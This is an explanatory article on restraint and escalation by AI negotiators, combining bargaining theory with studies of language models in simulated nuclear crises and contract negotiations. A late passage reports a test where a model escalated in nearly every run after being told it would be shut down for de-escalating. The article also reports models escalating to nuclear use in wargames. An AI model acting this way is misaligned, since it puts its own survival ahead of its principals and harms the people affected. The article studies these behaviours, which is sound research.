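# Restraint and de-escalation in AI negotiators

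## What is restraint in a negotiation, and how does it differ from giving in?

Restraint in a negotiation is a party's choice not to use a means of harm or pressure it has available, or to use less of it. A union that could strike but keeps working during talks shows restraint, and it may be asking for the same wage as a union that is on strike. Restraint has long been a subject in diplomacy and labour relations, and it now concerns artificial intelligence too, because companies let AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) bargain for them. An agent's principal is the person, firm or state it negotiates for, and its counterpart is the other side, whether human or machine.

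AI negotiators are most established in supplier contracts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Walmart began renegotiating with suppliers through Pactum's automated platform in 2022, because its staff could not have handled so many contracts individually. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone also run AI negotiators at scale, and that the resulting terms are binding. Consumer trades are at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude, the company's AI model, bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. Researchers also use models in war simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026),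 Payne had three models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis.

Anthropic did not make its market especially adversarial, and an agent that trades ping-pong balls pleasantly with a colleague's agent may behave quite differently when a counterpart threatens it. When a firm uses one agent in thousands of negotiations, the agent's habits are repeated in all of them. Counterparts can learn to threaten an agent that gives way to threats, while an agent that retaliates against every slight creates conflict with companies its principal needs. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers handle this. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), a Swedish account of that report, describes the problem as staying loyal to a client without steamrolling the other side. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that Anthropic wants its agents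 to keep a necessary scepticism about their counterparts without becoming excessively suspicious.

### A dispute over 100

Suppose a supplier and a manufacturer have to divide a joint gain of 100, and each has an AI agent bargain for it. If the agents fail to agree, a neutral arbitrator decides. Each side expects the arbitrator to award it half, but would lose 15 in fees and time. Each side's breakdown value, meaning what it can expect if the talks fail, is therefore 50 − 15 = 35. An offer below 35 is worse for that side than no deal.

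The supplier gains from any settlement that gives it more than 35. The manufacturer gains from any settlement that leaves it more than 35, so the supplier must get less than 65. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the supplier between 35 and 65 to a breakdown, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. The range is 30 wide, which equals the two sides' combined arbitration costs.

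What each side would get if talks failed affects a negotiation even when nobody mentions it. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes the MIT negotiation scholar Jared Curhan as saying that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when its counterpart treats it coldly.

A concession gives up part of what is in dispute. If the supplier's agent opened at 60 and now asks for 55, it has conceded 5. An agent can concede without being threatened. 凤凰网 reports that in a book-trading test Anthropic ran among its staff in September 2026, some agents knowingly took books lower on their own person's list so that everybody would get one.

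The supplier can also hurt the manufacturer by withholding a shipment, in which case the manufacturer loses 20 and the supplier loses 10. These losses are subtracted from whatever each side gets when the dispute ends. If the supplier withholds the shipment and the agents then settle on an even split, the supplier ends with 40 and the manufacturer with 30. If they go to arbitration instead, the supplier ends with 25 and the manufacturer with 15. Escalation is any move that raises the harm done or threatened in a dispute, so withholding the shipment is escalation, and so is a new threat to withhold it.

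### Why sides with a deal available still miss it

If a range of better deals exists, it is odd that anyone ends up in arbitration. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines the same puzzle for states. He argues that both sides know beforehand that they will lose money and soldiers by fighting, so they should prefer to agree on the result they expect from the war and avoid those losses. A common explanation of war, that each side expects to gain more by fighting than it loses, therefore doesn't explain why they fail to agree.

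Two states, A and B, are dividing something of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything, but fighting reduces what A gets by *c*<sub>A</sub> and what B gets by *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If A's share in a peaceful deal is *x*, A prefers the deal to war when *x* is more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B prefers it when *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Because *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are both above zero, there are always deals that both states prefer to war.

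In Fearon's own example, two sides can divide $100 or fight over it, with an even chance of winning and a cost of $20 each. War is therefore worth $30 to either side, and both would do better with any division from $31–$69 to $69–$31. If the cost were 15, the limits would be 35 and 65, as in the supplier example. The reasoning extends plausibly from war to arbitration, since Fearon says his analysis exactly parallels work by legal economists on why litigants fail to settle before trial.

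The result assumes that there is a true probability of winning, even if the sides disagree about what it is, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. If the sides dislike risk, the range gets wider. Given these assumptions, Fearon sees two serious reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a deal, and a third that he finds less compelling.

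One serious reason is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In the $100 game, if each side is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. The supplier and the manufacturer have the same problem when the awards they expect add up to more than 130. If each expects the arbitrator to award it 70, for example, each values arbitration at 55, and 100 is not enough to give both sides 55.

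Over-optimism alone does not explain why two rational sides fail to agree, because they could compare their evidence and correct each other. Fearon argues that they don't because each does better by exaggerating. The supplier's agent will call its case strong whether it is or not, so the manufacturer's agent learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, and three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Silence can also be rational. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason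 to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

Even when the two sides agree about who would win, they can fail to reach a deal because one may not know how costly a breakdown would be for the other. Suppose the manufacturer's agent offers the supplier 40, assuming that arbitration would cost the supplier 15. If the true cost is only 5, the supplier's breakdown value is 45 and it will refuse. Fearon shows that a side with moderate costs of its own will often take this risk knowingly, since a larger demand gets it a better deal if the counterpart accepts.

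The other serious reason is inability to commit, which can be a problem even when neither side has any secrets. A state that will be stronger next year cannot bind itself not to ask for more then, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A manufacturer about to bring in a second supplier is in a similar position. Its agent may sincerely promise to leave the current supplier's price alone, but will have a strong incentive to reopen it once the second supplier is in place. Fearon traces the problem to the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. Firms have courts, so the problem should matter less in supplier contracts than in international crises, except where a contract is short or leaves important terms open.

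Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain why bargaining fails. A dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, set off the Franco-Prussian War. But even when a stake can't be divided, parties can usually pay each other, link it to another issue, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. The problem hardly arises when the stake is money, as it is for the supplier and the manufacturer.

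Fearon sets aside another possibility that he considers very important in practice, which is that leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while other people bear the costs. An AI agent is in that position by design. Its principal pays the 15 for arbitration and the 10 for a missed shipment, and whether those costs affect the agent's choices depends on its training and instructions.

### Threats, and what holding back preserves

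A threat is a statement that harm will follow unless the counterpart does what is demanded. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. For example, "If you file for arbitration, we will hold the next shipment" is deterrence, while "We are holding the shipment until you accept 60" is compellence.

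Deterrent and compellent threats differ in who has to act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and if it works, nothing happens. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and often the side making it has to start the punishment and continue until the counterpart complies. That side therefore has to choose a punishment it can endure. For example, a supplier that withholds goods to get a price of 60 loses money while it waits.

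Pressure of this sort can work. Schelling recalls that in June 1945 French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and that Truman told de Gaulle there would be no more American supplies until they left. The troops withdrew, but the French army depended entirely on those supplies, and the demand was plain and easy to meet. Schelling also insists that a threat is only half of a bargain. The other half is an assurance that the harm will not follow if the counterpart complies, because otherwise the counterpart gains nothing by complying.

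Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." He adds that this power works best in reserve, because people are moved by the harm still to come. The supplier's figures show why. Once the manufacturer has missed its shipment, the 20 and the 10 are gone whether the sides settle or not, and the range of deals over the original 100 still runs from 35 to 65. Only the prospect of a further loss could push the manufacturer toward 65. A supplier that keeps shipping still has its leverage, but it can show restraint only if it has something to withhold.

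### Four replies to an ultimatum

Suppose the supplier's agent has proposed an even split. The manufacturer's agent replies that the supplier must accept 40 today or the manufacturer will file for arbitration. The supplier's agent has four possible replies worth distinguishing. In the table, the supplier's result comes first.

| Conduct | What the supplier's agent does | If the manufacturer agrees | If the manufacturer files |
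|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Accepts 40 | 40 and 60 | Does not arise |
| Stubbornness | Insists on 70, keeps shipping | 70 and 30 | 35 and 35 |
| Retaliation | Asks for 50, withholds the shipment | 40 and 30 | 25 and 15 |
| Restraint with firm interests | Asks for 50, keeps shipping | 50 and 50 | 35 and 35 |

Submission makes some sense on these numbers, since 40 is better than 35, but it lets the ultimatum set the price. The agent did not assess whether the manufacturer would really file, although filing would leave the manufacturer with 35 when 50 was on offer. A counterpart that notices this can deliver another ultimatum next time and ask the supplier to take 36. An agent's exploitability is the amount a counterpart can gain by learning how the agent responds. If the manufacturer's agent had instead produced documents showing that an arbitrator would probably favour its side, the same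 move to 40 might have been a sensible concession, because it would have been a response to evidence rather than to an ultimatum.

The stubborn agent harms no one and is perfectly restrained by the definition above, but it still fails its principal. Its demand for 70 leaves the manufacturer 30, which is less than arbitration would bring, so the manufacturer files for arbitration and both sides get 35. An agent can be firm about an interest and still look for terms the counterpart could accept, which this one has stopped doing.

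Retaliation looks like strength, but it is expensive. Withholding the shipment cost the supplier 10, so it would need a settlement of 60 to end up as well off as with an even split and no retaliation, and the range ends at 65. If it still asks for 50, it can end up with at most 40, which it could have had by submitting. The better argument for retaliation is deterrence. Schelling notes that a reprisal cannot undo the deed but can make it a net loss for whoever did it, and so less tempting to repeat. This matters when the same parties will meet again, and a calculation for a single negotiation leaves it out.

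A restrained agent that holds firm on its interests refuses the 40, repeats its case for 50 and lets the shipment leave on schedule. It can also say that it is prepared for arbitration, because this threatens nothing beyond the breakdown that both sides already face. This reply is a gamble with an expected value to the supplier of 50*q* + 35(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the manufacturer's agent drops its ultimatum and accepts the even split. That is more than 40 whenever *q* is above one third. If the ultimatum is very likely genuine and the parties will never deal again, taking the 40 earns more.

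So the agent must decide both what to ask for and what harm to use in asking. It can reduce either the demand or the harm without reducing the other. The models in Payne's simulated crises sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The supplier's agent could do the reverse, cutting its demand from 60 to 50 and stopping the shipment in the same message.

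## What do AI models do when a simulated crisis turns hostile?

Much of what researchers know about how AI models behave under threat comes from simulated wars. They tell a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text) that it leads a country, describe a crisis and ask for its next move. In a nuclear standoff, as in a negotiation over a supplier contract, the model has to decide how much to harm an opponent that is making the same decision, though the two situations are otherwise very different. Simulations also let researchers rerun a crisis with one thing changed.

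### The first wargames

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, act for rival nations. The models could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, and order cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes. All five escalated, in patterns the researchers found hard to predict, and the nations tended to enter arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. One of the three starting situations was neutral, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on how users can reduce such escalation. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalation, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, so the danger lay mostly in rare outliers.

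Payne also cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models agreed on the broad response, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted significantly when the scenario changed. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The study is unusual in including human players, which Payne's own study lacks. Without them, it is hard to say whether a model's rate of escalation is high.

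### Payne's crisis game

In February 2026, Payne added a long game in which models could gain or lose a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. One side led a state with better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led a state with a larger army.

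In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then publicly signalled its intentions and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had ranked from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). The models saw only the descriptions, not the numbers. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of an accident, which moved the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

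The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A large enough lead ended the game. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached or passed each escalation level.

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
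| Tactical (battlefield) nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are based on 14 games per model, counting a model's game against itself twice, so one game changes a percentage by about seven points. In 95% of all games, at least one side crossed the tactical line. That figure may overstate how often a side used a weapon, because it counts every action ranked 450 or higher, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats.

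Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war, on turn 4 of a game in which the scenario warned of an imminent enemy strike. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents. It had chosen 950 (a final warning) in one game and 725 (a set of tactical strikes) in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these wars as choices, but his main text is clear that they were not.

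Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27%), though this figure would be more informative alongside the rate of de-escalation when nobody had made a threat. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7.

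### The moves that no model chose

Payne (2026) writes in his plain-language summary, *Shall we play a game?*, that when models were losing, they "escalated or died trying". Eight of the 30 actions ranked below zero, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action any model chose was "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis. Models chose it 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices.

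Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. A side that pulled back while its opponent advanced lost territory and got nothing in return. Fighting wore down both armies, but whoever held more territory won, so avoiding those losses did not count toward the result. The supplier and the manufacturer both gain by avoiding arbitration, but the states in this game had no similar reason to avoid fighting. The models' instructions also discouraged giving way. In one scenario, the model read that "appearing weak or indecisive" would cause its allies to defect.

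Some of the eight unused actions are not concessions. A state can cease military activity and propose a ceasefire, reduce patrols, or make symbolic gestures of restraint, the mildest of the eight, without giving up its claim. A negotiator's refusal to surrender would be unremarkable, and often welcome to its principal. It is more worrying that the models never proposed a ceasefire, even if the rules made that disadvantageous too.

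### How opponents exploited GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 played four of them against other models and lost all four. It was restrained only in relative terms. Its average action in open-ended games ranked 78, just below a full-scale conventional assault, while Claude's average was 187, well into nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 rarely escalated that far. Over the whole tournament, it did what it had signalled about three quarters of the time, and otherwise it usually did less.

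GPT-5.2's opponents noticed its restraint. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had "consistently de-escalated below their signals", and kept advancing. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but did not change course. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had earned credibility for passivity, which invited the aggression that credibility is supposed to deter.

The other 12 games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the model with more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models. Its average action rose from 78 to 200, and it crossed the tactical nuclear line in every game. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and wrote of GPT-5.2 that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won by a knockout. Gemini also misjudged GPT-5.2 in the two games where GPT-5.2 had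 its accidents, predicting a conventional offensive in one and only a threat in the other.

GPT-5.2 held back from escalation, but it also made 241 conditional threats in the tournament, against Claude's 34, and often failed to act on them. In one open-ended game it promised "appropriate measures" against any nuclear use when Claude had already reached that level and GPT-5.2 itself was still only signalling. Its opponents were therefore learning both that it avoided escalation and that its threats were empty. The tournament cannot show how an equally restrained model would have done if it had made fewer threats, so it does not establish that restraint loses.

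Unlike the supplier's agent, GPT-5.2 also had no arbitrator to turn to. In Payne's game, a state that declined to escalate kept losing territory, and nothing limited its losses. This is a fair model of some international crises but a poor one of most disputes between firms that can go to court.

When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran for all 40 turns, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, and they finished almost level. Payne calls this a stalemate caused by mutual passivity, but it was arguably the best result of the tournament for the people of the two countries. A different opponent could exploit the same conduct that was harmless here, so a single win rate is a poor measure of it.

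### Was it the deadline?

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's reversal to time pressure, but he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliance leadership and the rise of a rival power. The games with deadlines were about a winner-take-all race for minerals, a feared first strike, a plot to overthrow the government and a military standoff. In the first-strike scenario, models read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction," which might lead a model to escalate with or without a deadline.

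GPT-5.2's opponents also differed. It played Claude, the strongest player without deadlines, in three of its four open-ended games and three of its eight games with deadlines. Chance alone is a weak explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its 12 games, there would have been about a 3% chance that none were in the four open-ended games. Payne also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back despite the warning. This suggests that the deadline itself made the difference, but he mentions those rounds only in passing.

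In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models played a game in which each chose, every period, to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. The best result for a model was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. Games could last at most ten periods, but in the basic version the models did not know this. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini played 20 games each, and 65% of these ended in an attack, though none of Sonnet's did. When Chupilkin told the models that there would be exactly ten periods and changed nothing else, all 80 games ended in an attack.

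The models often gave the textbook reason, backward induction. In period 10 there is no future cooperation to protect, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both sides can foresee this in period 9, so restraint then will not be reciprocated, and they should attack. The same reasoning applies to period 8 and so on back to the start. Accordingly, 60 of the 80 wars broke out in the first period.

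GPT-5.2 followed a different pattern in Payne's games, where half of all games with deadlines ended within two turns of the limit. A side that is behind with one turn left has little to lose by gambling, which is a different motive from expecting cooperation to collapse. Chupilkin's result therefore confirms that a known end can make models more aggressive, but not why GPT-5.2 struck late. Both motives exist in business, where quarters end, contracts expire and ultimatums run out. Staying calm in an open-ended test therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave near a deadline.

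When Chupilkin gave the models a public message channel, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%, even though a model could promise peace and then attack. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one round ahead, so that neither needed to fear a surprise.

### Newer models and single decisions

Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's study. Most tests of the newer models involve a single decision instead of a whole game, so researchers can repeat each test many more times.

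The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, to recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

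The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, so a principal who tried such a model once would learn very little about what it would do next time. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the states' real doctrines.

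Touchent (2026) got very different numbers in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The nine models he tested advised a nuclear-armed state in the final round of a contest with an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected the model to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. In one version, the state was so far ahead that it would win without launching. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. When the state was losing badly, Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs.

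GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games, and launched in every English run of Touchent's study. Any description of the model as hawkish or dovish should therefore specify what the test required.

The most recent test is informal and self-published. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) put models from five developers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, in charge of responding to a minor naval incident without casualties. All five chose a diplomatic protest over sanctions and mobilisation every time. When he added that parliament would shut the AI down if it de-escalated again, four of the models still de-escalated in all or nearly all runs, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300. An agent that escalates under this threat has put its own survival ahead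 of its principal's interest in avoiding a war.

In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, the model had to decide whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 on the other side. Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5. A model can therefore seem restrained on average while treating particular counterparts harshly. Tests like these are good at exposing such failures, but Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that a model that passes them is not necessarily safe.

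### Why do the models escalate?

One explanation is the text the models were trained on. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and that much less has been written on how to de-escalate a war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public text learns the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie consider this account plausible but have not tested it.

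When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons directs the model's attention to the victims. However, French prompts also eliminated Sonnet's launches when the state was already winning, and five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language. Telling Sonnet which language to reason in also had a large effect by itself, since it launched in only 40% of runs before Touchent told it to do all its thinking in English.

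Payne's hypothesis concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the ones people prefer. Raters tend to reward diplomatic language, so the model may come to treat de-escalation as good in itself. Payne thinks this training produced GPT-5.2's restraint, which was strong, though the prospect of certain defeat could overcome it. Even when that happened, GPT-5.2 confined its strikes to military targets and stopped short of full nuclear war. Panda and Reddie summarise Payne as blaming the training for escalation, which is close to the reverse of his argument. Payne concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove his hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini escalated so readily, since their developers use human feedback too.

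A third possibility is that models escalate because of how the games are set up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. They first gave the models no goals and let them write their own moves. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war by finding off-ramps, meaning ways to stop escalating without giving up more than they could accept. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides found off-ramps again, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

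This is suggestive, but they had "just a few runs each" of the three versions. Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers change often, so a result from so few runs could be luck. The explanation does fit the larger studies. Touchent's prompt demanded victory and Payne's rules rewarded the more escalatory side, whereas Jensen and colleagues kept no score and saw very little nuclear use. This matters for commercial agents because "settle this on our terms" is an ordinary instruction from a principal.

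A model may also escalate because most of the moves on the list it must choose from are hostile. League and Dawson's third version suggests that models can use nuclear weapons even without a list, but it does not show whether a list makes this more likely. Jensen and colleagues checked their own list by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects tested, including arms control, models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two reviewers matched 28 of these to the option the model usually chose anyway.

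So the menu probably did not distort those results much, except that it did not allow offers to cooperate on conditions, which matter in negotiation. All 14 of the models' alternatives on arms control were offers of this kind. Payne's menu does not include them either. A model could attach conditions to its public signals, but it could not choose to pull back only if its opponent did the same.

The evidence is strongest for the role of goals and rules, because GPT-5.2's behaviour changed enormously between games while its training stayed the same. But rules cannot explain everything, since under the same prompt, with victory already certain, GPT-5.2 always launched and Opus 4.6 never did. That difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. Most likely, the game creates pressure to escalate, and training determines how much of that pressure a model withstands.

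League and Dawson propose an experiment to test part of this. It would keep the model version and scenario fixed, and vary only whether the model picks its moves from a menu or writes its own, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

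## Does a calm negotiator get a worse deal?

GPT-5.2 lost territory in Payne's open-ended games because of its restraint, but those games rewarded whichever side escalated further. Ordinary bargaining over prices and contracts is a better test of whether calm negotiators get worse deals, and psychologists have studied it for decades. One difficulty is that "calm" can describe how a negotiator talks, how much it asks for, or how readily it concedes.

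### Tone, opening position and concessions

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has offered 40 and the supplier's agent is about to reply. It could thank the manufacturer for a thoughtful proposal, ask about the reasons for the number, and then request 62, combining a warm tone with an ambitious opening. It could instead write "50, final offer", which makes a modest demand coldly and leaves no room for concessions. Or it could coldly demand 62 and drop to 50 one message later. Someone who judged by tone alone would call the first reply soft, though it asks for 12 more than the "final offer" and concedes nothing.

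The shipment leaves on schedule in all these cases, so each of these replies is compatible with restraint.

### What human negotiators gain by being hard

The broadest evidence on people comes from *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis that pools 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardline negotiators, who demand a lot and concede little, earned more money on average. Softline negotiators, who concede willingly in the hope that the counterpart will follow, did better on feelings and relationships. There is much more evidence on money, with 135 measured effects compared with 30 for feelings and relationships.

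The hard line earned most when negotiators could see each other, the counterpart was male, and negotiators knew the bargaining range and were told to maximise their own result. The soft line earned most when negotiators accurately matched the counterpart's concessions. In *Negotiation strategies*, a press report on the study, Hüffmeier suggests that dominance is probably easier to signal in person. An AI agent that bargains in text lacks that advantage and seldom knows the point at which its counterpart would walk away, so the average benefit of a hard line may overstate what such an agent can expect.

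Hüffmeier and colleagues had predicted that the soft line would do better when an impasse (a negotiation that ends without agreement) was a serious and costly risk, but it did not. Perhaps the counterpart fears an impasse too, and a negotiator who refuses to concede can profit from that.

Tone seems to matter separately. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared a "warm and friendly" style with a "tough and firm" one, holding first offers constant and tracking concessions, and found that the tough style got better prices. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), firm messages won larger discounts when the researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist, and warm buyers paid 15% more on average in a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl.

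First offers also have a large effect. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies with 16,334 participants, reports a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement.

A hard line also leads to more impasses. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023), participants negotiated with someone who was secretly working for the researchers and followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions made an impasse more likely, more because of the value participants lost than because of any breach of the norm that people should return favours. Participants became angry and concluded that the counterpart did not really want an agreement.

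Mertes and colleagues also point out that researchers often leave impasses out of their analysis, or design experiments that discourage them. This can make hard negotiators look more successful than they are. Suppose a hard agent for the supplier settles at 52 on average but reaches a deal in only 70% of negotiations, while a softer agent settles at 49 in 90% of them. Among completed deals, the hard agent is ahead by 3. If the failed negotiations go to arbitration and bring in 35 each, the hard agent averages 46.9 overall and the softer one 47.6. Impasses hurt a side less when its breakdown value is higher, so if arbitration were worth 45 to the supplier, the hard agent would lead again, by 49.9 to 48.6.

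The contract price doesn't always determine what a deal is worth. A supplier may need the manufacturer's help with forecasts, late payments or a redesigned part. George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) reports Hart and Schweitzer's finding that better economic results require better relationships in such cases, where the counterpart's morale affects what the negotiator eventually receives.

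### The MIT competition

In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and these agents held 180,098 negotiations with one another. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three role-plays: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding what mattered less to them in exchange for what mattered more.

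GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and sympathy for the counterpart's needs, and dominance meant firmness in pressing one's own needs. An agent could score high on both.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often, but not clearly so |
| Value claimed in the chair sale, counting impasses | More | More |
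| Points earned in completed contracts | Fewer | More |
| Value created, counting impasses | More | No clear gain |
| Counterpart's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents did well because their counterparts were less likely to walk away. In the deals they completed, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents. So the competition's results conflict less with the sugar-bowl experiment than they first appear to, because warmth can worsen the terms of a deal but still help an agent overall by making a deal more likely.

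Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. The analysis cannot separate the two effects. The satisfaction ratings came from AI agents, though in a separate check they correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.58).

The researchers compare their result with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with each other and "nice" programs did best. The comparison is looser than it sounds, because "nice" in Axelrod's sense meant never being the first to stop cooperating, and the programs had no tone of voice.

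Two entries described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) show that a negotiator can be friendly in tone and still bargain firmly. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

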